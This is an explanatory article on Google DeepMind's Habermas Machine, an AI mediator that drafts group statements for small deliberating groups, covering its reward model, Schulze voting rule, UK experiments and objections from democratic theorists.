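# The Habermas Machine: Google DeepMind's AI mediator for group deliberation

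## How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine reads a small group's written opinions on a political question and drafts a statement that the members can jointly endorse. Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, built it from language models, which are programs that learn to write by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described the system and its tests in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in October 2024.

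The designers call the text a group statement. It need not take one side, and it can record where the members still differ. The designers want it to provide common ground, meaning propositions that a group accepts as a shared basis for discussion, whether or not each member fully believes them. So a person may endorse a group statement as a fair account of the discussion while disagreeing with part of it.

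The project is a response to the practical limits of citizens' assemblies, in which residents chosen by lot to match the population hear evidence, discuss a public question and make recommendations. France, Canada and Iceland have all used large assemblies in deciding national policy. Assemblies are expensive and take a lot of time, and discussion only works in groups of limited size. Confident speakers also talk more than others, and a few people exaggerate their views to gain leverage. Christopher Summerfield, one of the designers, made much the same complaint to the press, and Taipei Times (2024) reported that he hoped the tool would give political leaders a better sense of what people think than surveys can.

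Assemblies of this kind draw heavily on deliberative democracy, the view that political decisions gain legitimacy from public reasoning among free and equal citizens. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), calls it a "talk-centric" model, in which counting votes is not enough and citizens must also give one another reasons. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that three democratic aims conflict here: equality, wide participation and careful deliberation. A general election does well on equality and participation but poorly on deliberation, while an assembly of a hundred people leaves almost everyone out. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) presents the machine as one possible way to ease that conflict.

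The machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who did much to develop the theory of deliberative democracy. Its designers cite his idea that rational people will come to agree in public debate if the conditions for discussion are ideal. Democratic theorists dispute whether the machine is closely related to his ideas.

The Habermas Machine's method comes from professional mediation, where it is called caucus mediation. The mediator deals privately with each party, without the parties talking to each other, and then proposes something that all of them might accept. Because group members never argue face to face, nobody can dominate the discussion or be forced to voice an unpopular opinion in front of strangers. The designers concede that the group also loses gesture, tone and the chance to get to know the people on the other side.

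### The 2022 version

DeepMind had published a forerunner two years earlier, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the UK, mostly strangers to one another, and put them in groups of four or five. Each member wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to renationalise the railways. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), then drafted what the researchers called a consensus statement.

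One of these drafts addresses whether to lower the speed limit on roads. The first participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted lower limits in some built-up areas, with better enforcement. The second wanted lower limits generally, because of pollution, fuel, tyre particles and road deaths. The third was mostly content and liked the reduced limits near schools and parks. The model's draft called current limits appropriate, cited "a need to enforce speed limits more strictly" where there are many pedestrians, and suggested educating people about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. It omitted the second participant's demand for generally lower limits and mentioned fuel use and pollution only as topics for public education. A mediator has to estimate whether that participant would find this acceptable.

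The 2022 system made the estimate with a reward model, which is a language model that outputs a score instead of text. Chinchilla drafted 16 candidates. The reward model took each member's opinion separately and scored how strongly that member would agree with each draft. A social welfare function, a formula that economists use to turn individual benefits into one figure for a whole group, combined the scores, and the draft with the highest figure won. The formula was

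W_α = [ (1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

where u_i is member i's predicted agreement, n is the size of the group and α sets how heavily inequality counts against a draft. With α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, which is the utilitarian version. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score in the group. That is the Rawlsian version, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off person fares under them. (At α = 1 the formula needs a separate definition, the geometric mean.)

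Suppose agreement is scored from 1 to 7. Draft X would get a 6 from four members and a 2 from the fifth, while draft Y would get a 5 from all five. The utilitarian rule picks X because its average score is higher, at 5.2 compared with 5.0. The Rawlsian rule picks Y because its least satisfied member would give it a 5, compared with a 2 for X.

The forerunner worked reasonably well. Participants preferred their favourite machine draft to their favourite opinion from another group member 65% of the time. Of the rounds that began with the group split, 40.8% produced a draft that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The researchers also left some opinions out of the model's input without telling participants. People whose opinions were left out agreed with the resulting drafts about half a point less, on a seven-point scale, than people whose opinions were included, so the drafts depended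 on who was in the group and were not just agreeable prose.

However, the choice of welfare function did not reliably change average agreement or the agreement of the most reluctant member. Bakker and colleagues note that the utilitarian drafts already improved on the baselines by both measures.

The designers therefore had little empirical reason to prefer one formula over another, and they now argue on principle for abandoning all of them. Averaging scores assumes that a 6 from one person means the same as a 6 from another, which Tessler, Evans and colleagues call questionable. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the fifth member's score for Y in the example above had been an exaggerated 7 instead of an honest 5, Y's average would have risen to 5.4 and Y would have won.

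With rankings, members can't change the result by stating their preferences more strongly. The 2024 system records only that four members prefer X to Y and one prefers Y to X, so the result stays 4 to 1. But rankings also don't show that the four would have been nearly as happy with Y, or that the fifth finds X hard to accept.

### One round of deliberation

A session with the 2024 system lasted about an hour and covered three questions, roughly 15 minutes each. Participants rated their position on each question before the first round and after the last, which let the designers measure whether groups had moved closer together. Participants knew that an algorithm was writing the group statements.

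A round began with group members, usually five, spending five minutes privately writing their opinions in 10 to 200 words. The average opinion was 65 words long, and most people gave a reason as well as a position. The machine used all the opinions to write several initial group statements, normally four. Members rated how much they agreed with each statement and, separately, the quality of its argument. They then ranked the statements, and a voting rule used the rankings to choose a winner.

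Each member then read the winning statement and wrote a private critique of it, saying, for instance, that it had missed a point or leaned too far one way. The machine used the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write a set of revised statements, which the members rated and ranked as before. Finally, each member chose between the first winner and the revised winner and filled in a short survey. The design allows more than one round of revision, but the experiments used only one.

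A post on the forum LessWrong, *Habermas Machine*, retells one session from the supplement to the *Science* article, in which five people considered whether voting should be compulsory. The session tested the full machine against three stripped-down variants, and the full machine's statement won the first vote. The statement said that compulsory voting might have benefits but came down mainly against it. It also proposed that the government invest in raising turnout without coercion, which none of the five had suggested. The revised statements differed from it only in small details, and by the end four of the five opposed fines for not voting. The fifth, who had stopped taking part by the critique phase, still disagreed.

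The proposal about turnout goes beyond summary. Good human mediators also suggest ideas that neither side has thought of, and these often help stalled negotiations move forward. But this means the machine can add content to a political discussion as well as report it, and members protect themselves against a bad addition through their critiques and votes.

### The questions and the training data

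The researchers wrote 175 discussion questions by hand and had Chinchilla, a language model, generate 10,000 more in the same style. They then reviewed the results for safety, ethics, clarity and the likelihood of a varied discussion, which left about 5,500. These included whether to lower the voting age to 16 and whether to privatise the National Health Service. The forerunner used the same method on a smaller scale, with 152 handwritten questions and 3,500 generated ones, of which 2,922 were left after the researchers removed any likely to draw extremist views or discriminatory language. Palomo Hernández objects that generating questions this way lets an AI system set the political agenda.

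For training, the designers used 1,630 of the questions, which 2,473 people discussed in 578 groups. (The 2026 paper puts the number of people at 2,110.) They sorted the questions into 105 clusters by topic and kept 12 topics out of the training so they could later test the machine on new subjects.

Quality ratings from these discussions trained the model that writes the statements, and rankings trained the model that predicts which statements people will prefer.

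The model that writes the statements is again Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one particular task. According to *Habermas Machine*, the examples were the system's own earlier group statements that participants had rated above 5 out of 7 for quality on average. The designers went through three such cycles, each with new participants and about 5,000 examples. In the 2022 work, they explained that they did not also select examples by agreement because they wanted the drafts to keep a variety of stances for the later selection step to choose from.

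The predictor is the personalised reward model, a much smaller version of Chinchilla with 1.4 billion parameters. Unlike the writer, which receives every opinion in the group, it receives only one member's opinion, along with the question and one candidate statement. In the second half of the round, it also receives that member's critique. It outputs a single number, the reward. A higher reward means the member should like the statement more.

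People had supplied rankings, not numbers, so the designers first broke each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four statements contains six: the top one beats three others, the next beats two, and the third beats the last. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, which connects rewards to choices:

P(i over j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

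The left side is the probability that the person prefers statement i to statement j, and r_i and r_j are the rewards of the two statements. Equal rewards give 50%. If r_i exceeds r_j by 1, the probability is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the formula gives high probabilities for the choices people made.

The formula is another reason to use rankings rather than averages. A large gap in reward means that a person's choice is easy to predict, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they feel strongly about it. Someone may reliably prefer one of two statements and hardly mind which wins. The machine keeps only the order of the rewards, and the gap sizes it discards were a doubtful measure of how strongly people feel.

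### Two elections

The machine simulates an election before the group's five members vote. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements. The personalised reward model scores every draft for each member, and ranking the drafts by score gives that member's predicted ballot. A voting rule then combines the five ballots to select the winning draft.

The machine repeats the procedure four times to produce four statements for the group. The members then cast real votes on these four winners, which are counted under the same rule. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) treats these two levels of voting as central to how the system works. The four runs generate 64 drafts, 16 in each, and 60 of them are eliminated on predicted votes alone. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) contrasts this with older online platforms such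 as Polis, where participants vote on statements that other participants wrote. In the Habermas Machine, the model supplies most of the votes as well as the statements. If it predicts a member's opinion wrongly, that member may never see the draft that would have suited them best.

Both elections use the Schulze method, which picks a winner from ranked ballots by comparing the options in pairs. For example, five members might rank three statements, A, B and C. Two members rank A over B over C, two rank C over B over A, and one ranks B over A over C.

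The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. B beats A by 3 to 2, because the two members who put C first and the one who put B first all prefer B to A. B also beats C by 3 to 2, because the two members who put A first and the one who put B first prefer B to C. B is therefore the group's choice, although only one member put it first. If only first places counted, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last. The method's result is attractive for a mediator because B is the statement here that both camps can accept.

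Now suppose the writer also produces A2, a copy of A with a few words changed, and every member ranks it right next to A. One of A's two supporters ranks A first and the other ranks A2 first. A, A2 and B then have one first-place vote each, and C has two. If only first places count, C wins outright because the copy has split A's vote, even though a majority of three prefers each of the other statements to C. Under the Schulze method, B still wins, because it beats A2 3 to 2, just as it beats A and C.

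Theorists call this property independence of clones, and it is the designers' main stated reason for choosing the rule. A language model that drafts 16 statements from the same five opinions will often repeat itself, and without such a rule the outcome could depend on how many drafts expressed the same idea. *Habermas Machine* also cites resistance to tactical voting.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose nine members prefer A to B by 6 to 3, B to C by 7 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 4, so that the majorities run in a circle. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, and a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest victory. A's direct win over B has a strength of 6, while the only chain from B to A runs through C and has a strength of 5. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5. A has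 the stronger chain against both B and C, so it wins despite the 5 to 4 majority for C over A, the narrowest of the three.

Chooi and colleagues doubt that this method is the right one for finding common ground. It is majoritarian, so a slim majority that agrees on its favourite gets it, however much the others dislike the result. They also point out that the protection against copies applies only when every voter ranks the copies together, with no other draft between them. If one member likes A's closing sentence, another objects to the version in A2, and both rank other drafts between the two, the number of similar drafts can affect the winner again. One would expect a single model working on a single set of opinions to produce near-copies like these, and it did so in the revised statements in the compulsory voting session.

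## What the designers found in experiments with UK participants

The voting rule's theoretical weaknesses would matter less if groups liked the statements it picks. Tessler and colleagues tested this, among other things, in seven experiments in 2023, all with adults living in the UK. They preregistered their sample sizes, exclusion rules and main analyses, committing to them publicly in advance. Some of the most striking results come from exploratory analyses, which deserve less weight because a researcher who looks for enough patterns will find a few that arose by chance.

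### The contest with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the designers recruited 439 participants into 75 groups of six and picked one member of each group at random to mediate. These mediators weren't professionals, but they were trained to write group statements, though the forum post *Habermas Machine* wrongly calls them untrained. They also earned a bonus, worth up to about half their base pay, for statements that the group preferred to the machine's. In each of four rounds, the other members compared one statement from the mediator with one from the machine. Nobody wrote critiques, so the comparison covered only the first half of the machine's normal procedure.

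Members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. A statistical model that accounted for repeated judgements estimated the machine's share at 57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.5% to 61.4%. The interval excludes 50%, but the lead is narrow, and the mediators were amateurs with only a few minutes to write. The designers put more emphasis on speed, since the machine needed seconds and the mediators needed minutes.

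Members also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements and thought them better argued. The odds of a rating above any given point on the seven-point scale were 1.36 times as high for agreement with the machine's statements and 1.54 times as high for their quality.

Some of the 56% may reflect a preference for longer statements. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, even though the designers had run several pilot tests to get longer texts from the mediators. Longer statements did better in the rankings and in both kinds of rating. The machine still led in the agreement ratings when the designers controlled for length, but they don't make this claim for the rankings or the other kind of rating.

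Another 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions rated the statements on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer and more informative (P = 0.001, where P is the probability of a difference at least this large if none really existed). They also found them less illogical, better at conveying the majority's view and less like the writer's personal opinion, with P values between 0.02 and 0.04. Only the result on clarity and information would pass a strict correction for nine comparisons, which would require a P below about 0.006.

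The raters saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions, whether they included the minority's view or how polarising they were. But the article's one-page summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, and Tessler and colleagues report in the abstract that people rated its statements as more "unbiased". The closest supporting finding is that the machine's statements read less like one person's opinion, which is narrower than fairness.

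A mediator might also win agreement by being vague. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), including Bakker, one of the machine's designers, looked for this in the machine's public data in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They counted a statement as ambiguous if readers would disagree about which concrete actions it allows, and they compared about 70 machine-written statements on each of eight topics. Vaguer statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while the share of members who disagreed hardly changed. The researchers had expected vaguer statements to attract broader support.

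So the machine does not seem to have won over opponents by being vague. But the comparison covers only the machine's own statements, so it can't show whether the human mediators wrote more plainly. The readers were also simulated by language models playing different stakeholders. The simulated scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with real people's scores on a separate set of American campus speech policies, and the researchers did not run this check on the Habermas Machine's statements.

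### What the critiques and components contribute

Three larger cohorts, totaling 1,692 people in 349 groups, completed 1,047 rounds of the full procedure, including critiques. Some discussions covered topics the designers had kept out of the training data. In the final choice of each round, members preferred the revised statement to the initial winning statement 68%, 64% and 66% of the time in the three cohorts. The preference remained after controlling for length.

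People may prefer a revised statement for reasons unrelated to its content. They see it last, and they have just spent effort criticising the previous version, so they may want to believe the effort was worthwhile, which psychologists call effort justification. To rule out these explanations, the designers ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as usual, but the machine received the critiques for only some of the statements that members then judged. Members saw all the statements at the same point in the session, after the same amount of work. They still ranked the statements based on critiques higher, again after controlling for length, so the machine had made some use of what people wrote.

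The designers also used the three larger cohorts for ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it matters. They compared the full machine, which had both a fine-tuned writer and a simulated election, with two versions that each had only one of these and with the original language model, which had neither. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election did most to produce statements that groups endorsed, and that fine-tuning the writer mattered less. This fits the result of the compulsory voting session, where the winning revised statement came from the version with a fine-tuned writer but no election. The revised statements in that session were nearly identical, so it made little difference how the system chose among them.

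If the election matters most, the accuracy of the personalised reward model matters just as much, because that model produces all the votes. Because of the ablations, only one statement in four came from the full machine in a session like the one on compulsory voting. The same cohorts supply the main evidence that groups became less divided, and some of that evidence probably comes from groups that were also reading statements from stripped-down versions.

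### Whether groups became less divided

The designers measured division with an index they call group agreement. Members rated positions such as "Taxes are too high" before and after the discussions, and the index is the difference in percentage points between the shares of members on each side. If four of five members agree and one disagrees, group agreement is 80 minus 20, or 60 points. A split of three to two gives 20 points and unanimity gives 100.

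The index changes only when members switch sides. A group's score can rise from 60 to 100 if one member moves from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree", but it stays the same if a member moves from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree".

Group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three cohorts, an average of about 8. When one member of a five-person group switches to the majority side, that group's agreement rises by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in every five groups. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort, and the other two cohorts showed similar shifts.

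Participants' own accounts are consistent with a modest effect. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and reported no change in 60.3%. When asked which text best expressed their current view, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion two-thirds of the time. Tessler and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view and usually felt they had influenced the outcome.

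Participants who read the group statements also learned what other people thought, which alone might have changed their opinions. The designers therefore ran an experiment in which 372 people in 75 groups rated one another's written opinions but saw no group statements. Group agreement did not change significantly (an estimated fall of half a point, P = 0.64). The change in agreement differed significantly between this experiment and the mediated ones (P = 0.006).

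The comparison is still narrower than the article's summary suggests when it refers to discussants who "directly exchanged views". These participants read and rated paragraphs, but they had no conversation, could not ask questions and wrote no critiques. The experiment shows that mediation did more than silent reading, but not that the machine does better than five people talking around a table, which is what a citizens' assembly would otherwise offer.

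In an exploratory analysis of the contest with human mediators, the designers found similar convergence in the rounds that the human won, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a machine. They suggest that caucus mediation may bring people together whoever does the mediating. This is plausible, and it would make the machine's advantage mainly speed and cost. But group members in those rounds had read both the machine's statement and the human's, so the analysis can't show which one brought them together.

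The designers also found that the later positions of people who endorsed the final statement more strongly reflected more of what the others had thought at the start. They take this as a sign that a good statement of common ground allows people to change their positions. The correlation could equally arise because people already open to the group's view both liked the statement more and moved further.

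### How much weight the minority gets

A group can become less divided because its minority gives up, so the designers checked whether the machine favoured the majority. To measure how far a text leaned towards one side, they used a text embedding, which turns a passage into a list of numbers (768 in this case) so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they embedded a plain yes, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and the corresponding no. They then scored every opinion and group statement by its position on the line between the two.

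They then worked out which weighted average of the members' positions best matched the group statement's position. Suppose the minority's opinions average 0 on the scale and the majority's average 100. A statement at 71 would mean the minority had a weight of 0.29, and a statement at 64 would mean it had a weight of 0.36.

Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their views received an average weight of 0.29 in the first statements, exactly their share. In the revised statements, the average weight rose to 0.36. The designers' explanation is that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects in its critiques, and the revision partly accommodates those objections. Since members also preferred the revised statements, the majority does not seem to have resented the concession.

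How much this proves depends on how accurate the scale is. Positions on it correlated with the positions participants had stated in the survey at r = 0.64, so it accounts for about 41% of the variation in those stated positions. That is good enough for averages over hundreds of rounds but poor for judging any one statement. The designers also report that 96% of group statements fell between the most extreme opinions in their group, but this is likely whenever a group contains people on both sides.

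A statement's position on a line also doesn't show why it landed there. It could be at 64 because it included the minority's best argument or because it hedged the majority's. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect for a related reason, because common ground often involves a new way of framing the issue that an average of opinions wouldn't capture. The outside raters, who read the statements themselves, found the machine no better than the human mediators at including the minority's view, although they judged only statements written without critiques. Chooi and colleagues object that the minority has influence only on average, so the minority in a particular group might have none.

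Although the text gave minority views extra weight, opinions moved more often towards the majority. Members disagreed at the outset in 803 of the 1,047 rounds. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority in 20% to 26%. This difference is unlikely to be random, because random changes of mind would tend to shrink the majority, which has more members to lose.

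The designers checked whether people moved towards the majority's view because they saw many statements leaning that way. They compared groups that saw many majority-leaning statements with groups that saw few, and found no relationship between the number of these statements and how far people moved (P = 0.37). They conclude that the content of the statements persuaded people, not repeated exposure to the majority's view. The result is compatible with that, but people might also move towards a view simply because they learn that most of the group holds it.

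### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants in the earlier experiments had come from an online platform for paid research tasks. For the last experiment, the designers used the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits for real citizens' assemblies. It selected 200 people to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions, three per session. They heard no expert testimony and had no fact-finding phase, so the event reproduced only the deliberation stage of an assembly, which is normally conducted in speech rather than writing.

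The main results held up: members endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the earlier cohorts had, and group agreement rose again. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the designers could also check whether groups that had no contact with one another moved in the same direction. In an exploratory analysis, they found some evidence of this on five questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | P value for the change in ratings |
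|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | below 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | below 0.001 |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | below 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | below 0.05 |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% | below 0.05 |

The designers call the last three results more marginal. With nine questions and a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce at least one false positive about four times in ten, so one of the three could easily be noise. The first two results are much stronger. National pride gained as many percentage points as prison numbers, but the test used the full rating scale, where the shift was less clear, and not just the share of people on each side.

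Opinions on Brexit barely changed. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) describes a talk by two of the designers. When a political scientist asked about deeply polarised topics such as Brexit, Tessler replied that the shifts in opinion were small but significant and that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

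People may change their answers because they have spent 15 minutes thinking about a question, so before-and-after figures like these need a comparison group that deliberated without the machine. The article describes no such group for the assembly, though the public data may contain one. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) reuses the assembly data and describes 174 sets of ratings in which five group members judged one another's opinions. The machine's ordinary procedure has no such step, but the experiment without group statements consisted of it. Some assembly groups may have gone without mediation, or members may have rated the opinions in addition to the machine's statements. The article doesn't compare groups with and without mediation within the assembly, so it is unknown how much the machine contributed to these shifts.

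The other worry is that the machine has political leanings. Opinions on prisons, asylum, the minimum wage and net zero all moved in the direction that the British left tends to favour, though opinions on national pride did not. The same language model wrote the statements for every group, so a slant in the model could push separate groups the same way without any of them reasoning towards a shared conclusion. To test for this, the designers calculated the proportion of statements for each group and question that leaned further towards "agree" than the group's median opinion. They then checked whether a higher proportion predicted a larger shift towards agreement. The estimated effect was 0.11 (standard error 0.07, P = 0.152), which they took as an argument against bias as the cause.

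With a P value of 0.152, the data are compatible with no effect but don't rule one out. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25, so the data are also compatible with an effect more than twice as large as the estimate, and most of the interval lies on the side that would indicate bias. To show that bias is negligible, the designers would have had to decide in advance the largest effect they would consider negligible, and then collect enough data to exclude anything larger.

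More data of the same kind would not settle the question either. The embedding scale is noisy, and noise in a predictor usually makes its effect look smaller than it is. The test also compares groups with one another, so if the machine leaned equally far in every group, the estimated effect could stay at zero while the whole assembly drifted the same way.

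## Why democratic theorists object, and how the designers reply

The machine's critics mostly accept the experimental results. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the philosophy and ethics of technology, calls them statistically sound in *Computation and Deliberation* (2024), a blog post for *Communications of the ACM*, but he disputes that the experiments involved deliberation at all.

### Deliberation without conversation

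Sætra asks readers to imagine people isolated in pods who make policy by interacting only with the machine. He sees deliberation as a social process that builds trust and understanding partly through friction, because emotional reactions show others what a person values. The designers treat avoiding this friction as an advantage, but Sætra thinks doing so removes the most useful part of deliberation. He also points out that the designers measured whether participants endorsed the statements, but not whether they came to trust, respect or empathise with people they disagreed with.

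Palomo Hernández goes further and compares the procedure to industrial automation, which splits a job into simple tasks so that each costs less. Participants write twice and vote twice, always alone, and the machine does everything in between. He concludes that people who only submit private opinions and never argue with each other are not deliberating.

The designers concede much of this. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues cite Sætra and agree that digital deliberation, and caucus mediation in particular, may struggle to create trust, empathy and reciprocity. They add that a policy with support in principle may fail in practice if the people involved don't trust each other.

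The designers reply that separation also eases social pressure. They add that the loss matters more for some purposes than others, since trust may be the main aim after a conflict, while a political or business group may mainly need to agree on a document. In surveys after the sessions, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and that they liked the process.

The surveys address only part of the objection, because someone can learn what opponents think without respecting them more. Tessler and colleagues also cite a study of Stanford University's online deliberation platform, where participants rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as discussions with a human one. But people on that platform talk by video, so the study is better evidence for machines that help people converse than for the Habermas Machine.

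Some reasons did reach other participants in the DeepMind experiments, because most people explained their opinions and the group statements drew on those explanations. But nobody could ask another member to clarify or defend a reason. If deliberation means that citizens justify their views to one another, Sætra and Palomo Hernández are right that this isn't deliberation. The experiments did not settle the separate question of whether conversation would have led to better conclusions.

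### Agreement as the goal

Palomo Hernández argues that the designers misunderstood Habermas when they named the machine after him. Habermas held that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their position, but he did not think discussion has to end in agreement. In a 2022 article he called consensus "unattainable". He valued a procedure in which people test political claims against each other's objections and can later challenge any conclusion, and even the rules of the discussion.

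Habermas, who has since died (Fuchs, *Reason and Communication*, 2026), rejected the association himself. According to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a post on a blog about his work, he told the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion. The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) adds that DeepMind did not have his approval. The company replied that it had "no intention of using the name Habermas" for any future project or service. Tessler and colleagues kept the name in their 2026 paper, which they had first presented a few days before the newspaper's report.

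A machine based on a misreading of Habermas could still be useful, and not all the philosophical critics reject the idea outright. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but he questions what kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine produces, whether that agreement is morally inclusive, and what idea of rationality the machine is built on. On the first point, two people may accept the same sentence because one has convinced the other, or because a program chose a sentence it correctly predicted neither would object to.

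Wichers makes a more political case in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*. She argues that by treating convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked, the designers decided before anyone took part that democracy aims at consensus. She draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict permanently. If Berlin was right, some political disagreements can only be managed, never resolved, and part of democracy's merit is that the losing side keeps its standing and can try again.

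The designers' best reply is that people can find common ground without reaching the same conclusion. A group statement could set out where members agree and where they disagree, so that they know what to negotiate or vote on next. Members might also accept an outcome they dislike because they think the process was fair. Tessler and colleagues add that the machine's output is a proposal, which people can criticise, change or reject. At least as far as the designers' intentions go, this answers Palomo Hernández's complaint that the machine's final statement is treated as closed to further debate.

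Neither account fits what the system learns to do very well. It learned from quality ratings and rankings, neither of which shows whether a group agrees. A draft saying that the members' views are irreconcilable could win if they ranked it above the alternatives, so Palomo Hernández is wrong that the design excludes such an ending. But a ranking always produces a winner, even if every member dislikes every draft. The participants' separate agreement ratings would reveal this, but the rule that picks the statement doesn't use them.

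The system doesn't reward an honest record of disagreement either. Suppose three members support a policy and two oppose it. One draft argues for the policy and briefly mentions the objections, while another describes the split and the reasons for it. If the three supporters prefer the first draft and the two opponents prefer the second, the first wins 3 to 2, and the group's statement supports a policy that two members reject. The designers describe the statements in the 2024 experiments as expressions of shared values, of the form "We believe ABC". They suggest that a record of disagreement could be another form of common ground.

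So the designers' reply describes something the machine can do but isn't particularly rewarded for doing. Wichers's criticism of how they measured success also stands, since a clear and accurate account of a lasting disagreement would score poorly on both endorsement and convergence if it neither changed people's views nor won their enthusiasm.

### Who sets the terms

Palomo Hernández bases his objection to the machine-generated questions on the political scientist Robert Dahl's view that the members of a democratic association must control its agenda. One of the designers' sample questions asked whether it would be good to "further increase taxes for corporations", wording that can suggest those taxes have already risen a lot. Another asked whether horoscopes are good for people to read, and Palomo Hernández wonders why the designers thought of that and not, for instance, the regulation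 of large technology companies. He also argues that a model that extrapolates from issues that divided people in the past will miss settled ones that a community might want to reopen.

These are fair criticisms of the experiments. But Palomo Hernández concedes that generating questions is not strictly part of the machine, which could work just as well on topics the participants chose. He also says that many of his criticisms apply to other organised forms of deliberation. Citizens' assemblies, for example, usually receive their topic from the government that convened them. Tessler and colleagues suggest using the machine in large online consultations to help the public set an assembly's agenda. The objection therefore applies to whoever runs the process, whether or not they use a machine.

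Palomo Hernández's other objection is that the machine is utilitarian, because it takes people's preferences as given and looks for the statement that satisfies them most. This describes the formula in the 2022 forerunner, but not the rankings that replaced it in 2024. His deeper complaint still applies, because combining rankings, like taking an average, starts from what people already want. He thinks deliberation should give people room to work out what they ought to want.

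Yet the procedure as a whole did change people's positions during the experiments. Palomo Hernández replies that the change came from a prediction of what people would accept, not from an exchange of reasons between equals. The designers attribute it to the content of the statements. The data can't rule out that some participants were only following the majority, which would fit his account better than theirs.

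Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter to *Science*, argue that participants may trust the machine because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model. Sætra worries that people who believe the machine is neutral will examine its statements less critically. But the evidence that people see it as neutral is weaker than he supposes, since the outside raters found its statements no fairer than those of human mediators.

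Tessler and colleagues see the explicit voting rule as an advantage because organisers can inspect and change it, for example to give minorities more weight. They also propose showing participants how the model predicts they will vote, so that participants can correct its mistakes. That would address errors about individuals but would not give participants a say over the rule itself. Wichers argues that being able to read a system's code is not the same as being able to contest the values in it.

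### Panels, parties and companies

*Science* published the 2024 article alongside Nyhan and Titiunik's commentary, *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024). Its title points to a difficulty for any panel of citizens, since someone with power still has to act on the panel's conclusions, however the panel reaches them. Palomo Hernández argues that democracy needs intermediary organisations to connect small discussions with the wider public, and that the machine leaves them out completely. Parties, trade unions and civic associations normally provide this connection.

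These organisations also last. A union that loses one negotiation will return for the next, so both sides have a reason to keep their bargains, and its members learn to accept compromises because they expect to gain from later ones. Five strangers who endorse a paragraph online have no such ties, and nobody is responsible for taking it further.

One of the designers' own examples can support this view. Tessler and colleagues begin their 2026 paper with the American system for allocating donor kidneys, whose old rules faced complaints of unfairness. Public consultation led to a new formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. The designers see only one serious limitation, the 20 years it took. But some of that time may have made the compromise possible, because people with opposing stakes had to keep dealing with one another until they found rules they could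 accept. A machine that writes an acceptable text in seconds would save drafting time, but it might also cut those dealings short.

Palomo Hernández also asks why Google would want to improve democracy. He suggests that a visibly beneficial use of AI could serve the company by making the public less worried about the technology and less inclined to demand regulation. He notes that Habermas himself blamed the market power of large internet corporations for damage to public debate. Palomo Hernández offers no evidence that the research has changed anyone's view of regulation, and a commercial motive would not make the experimental results false. The motive would matter much more if governments came to rely on a company's system to put their citizens' opinions into words. Tessler and colleagues list who should train and run such a system among the questions still to be settled.

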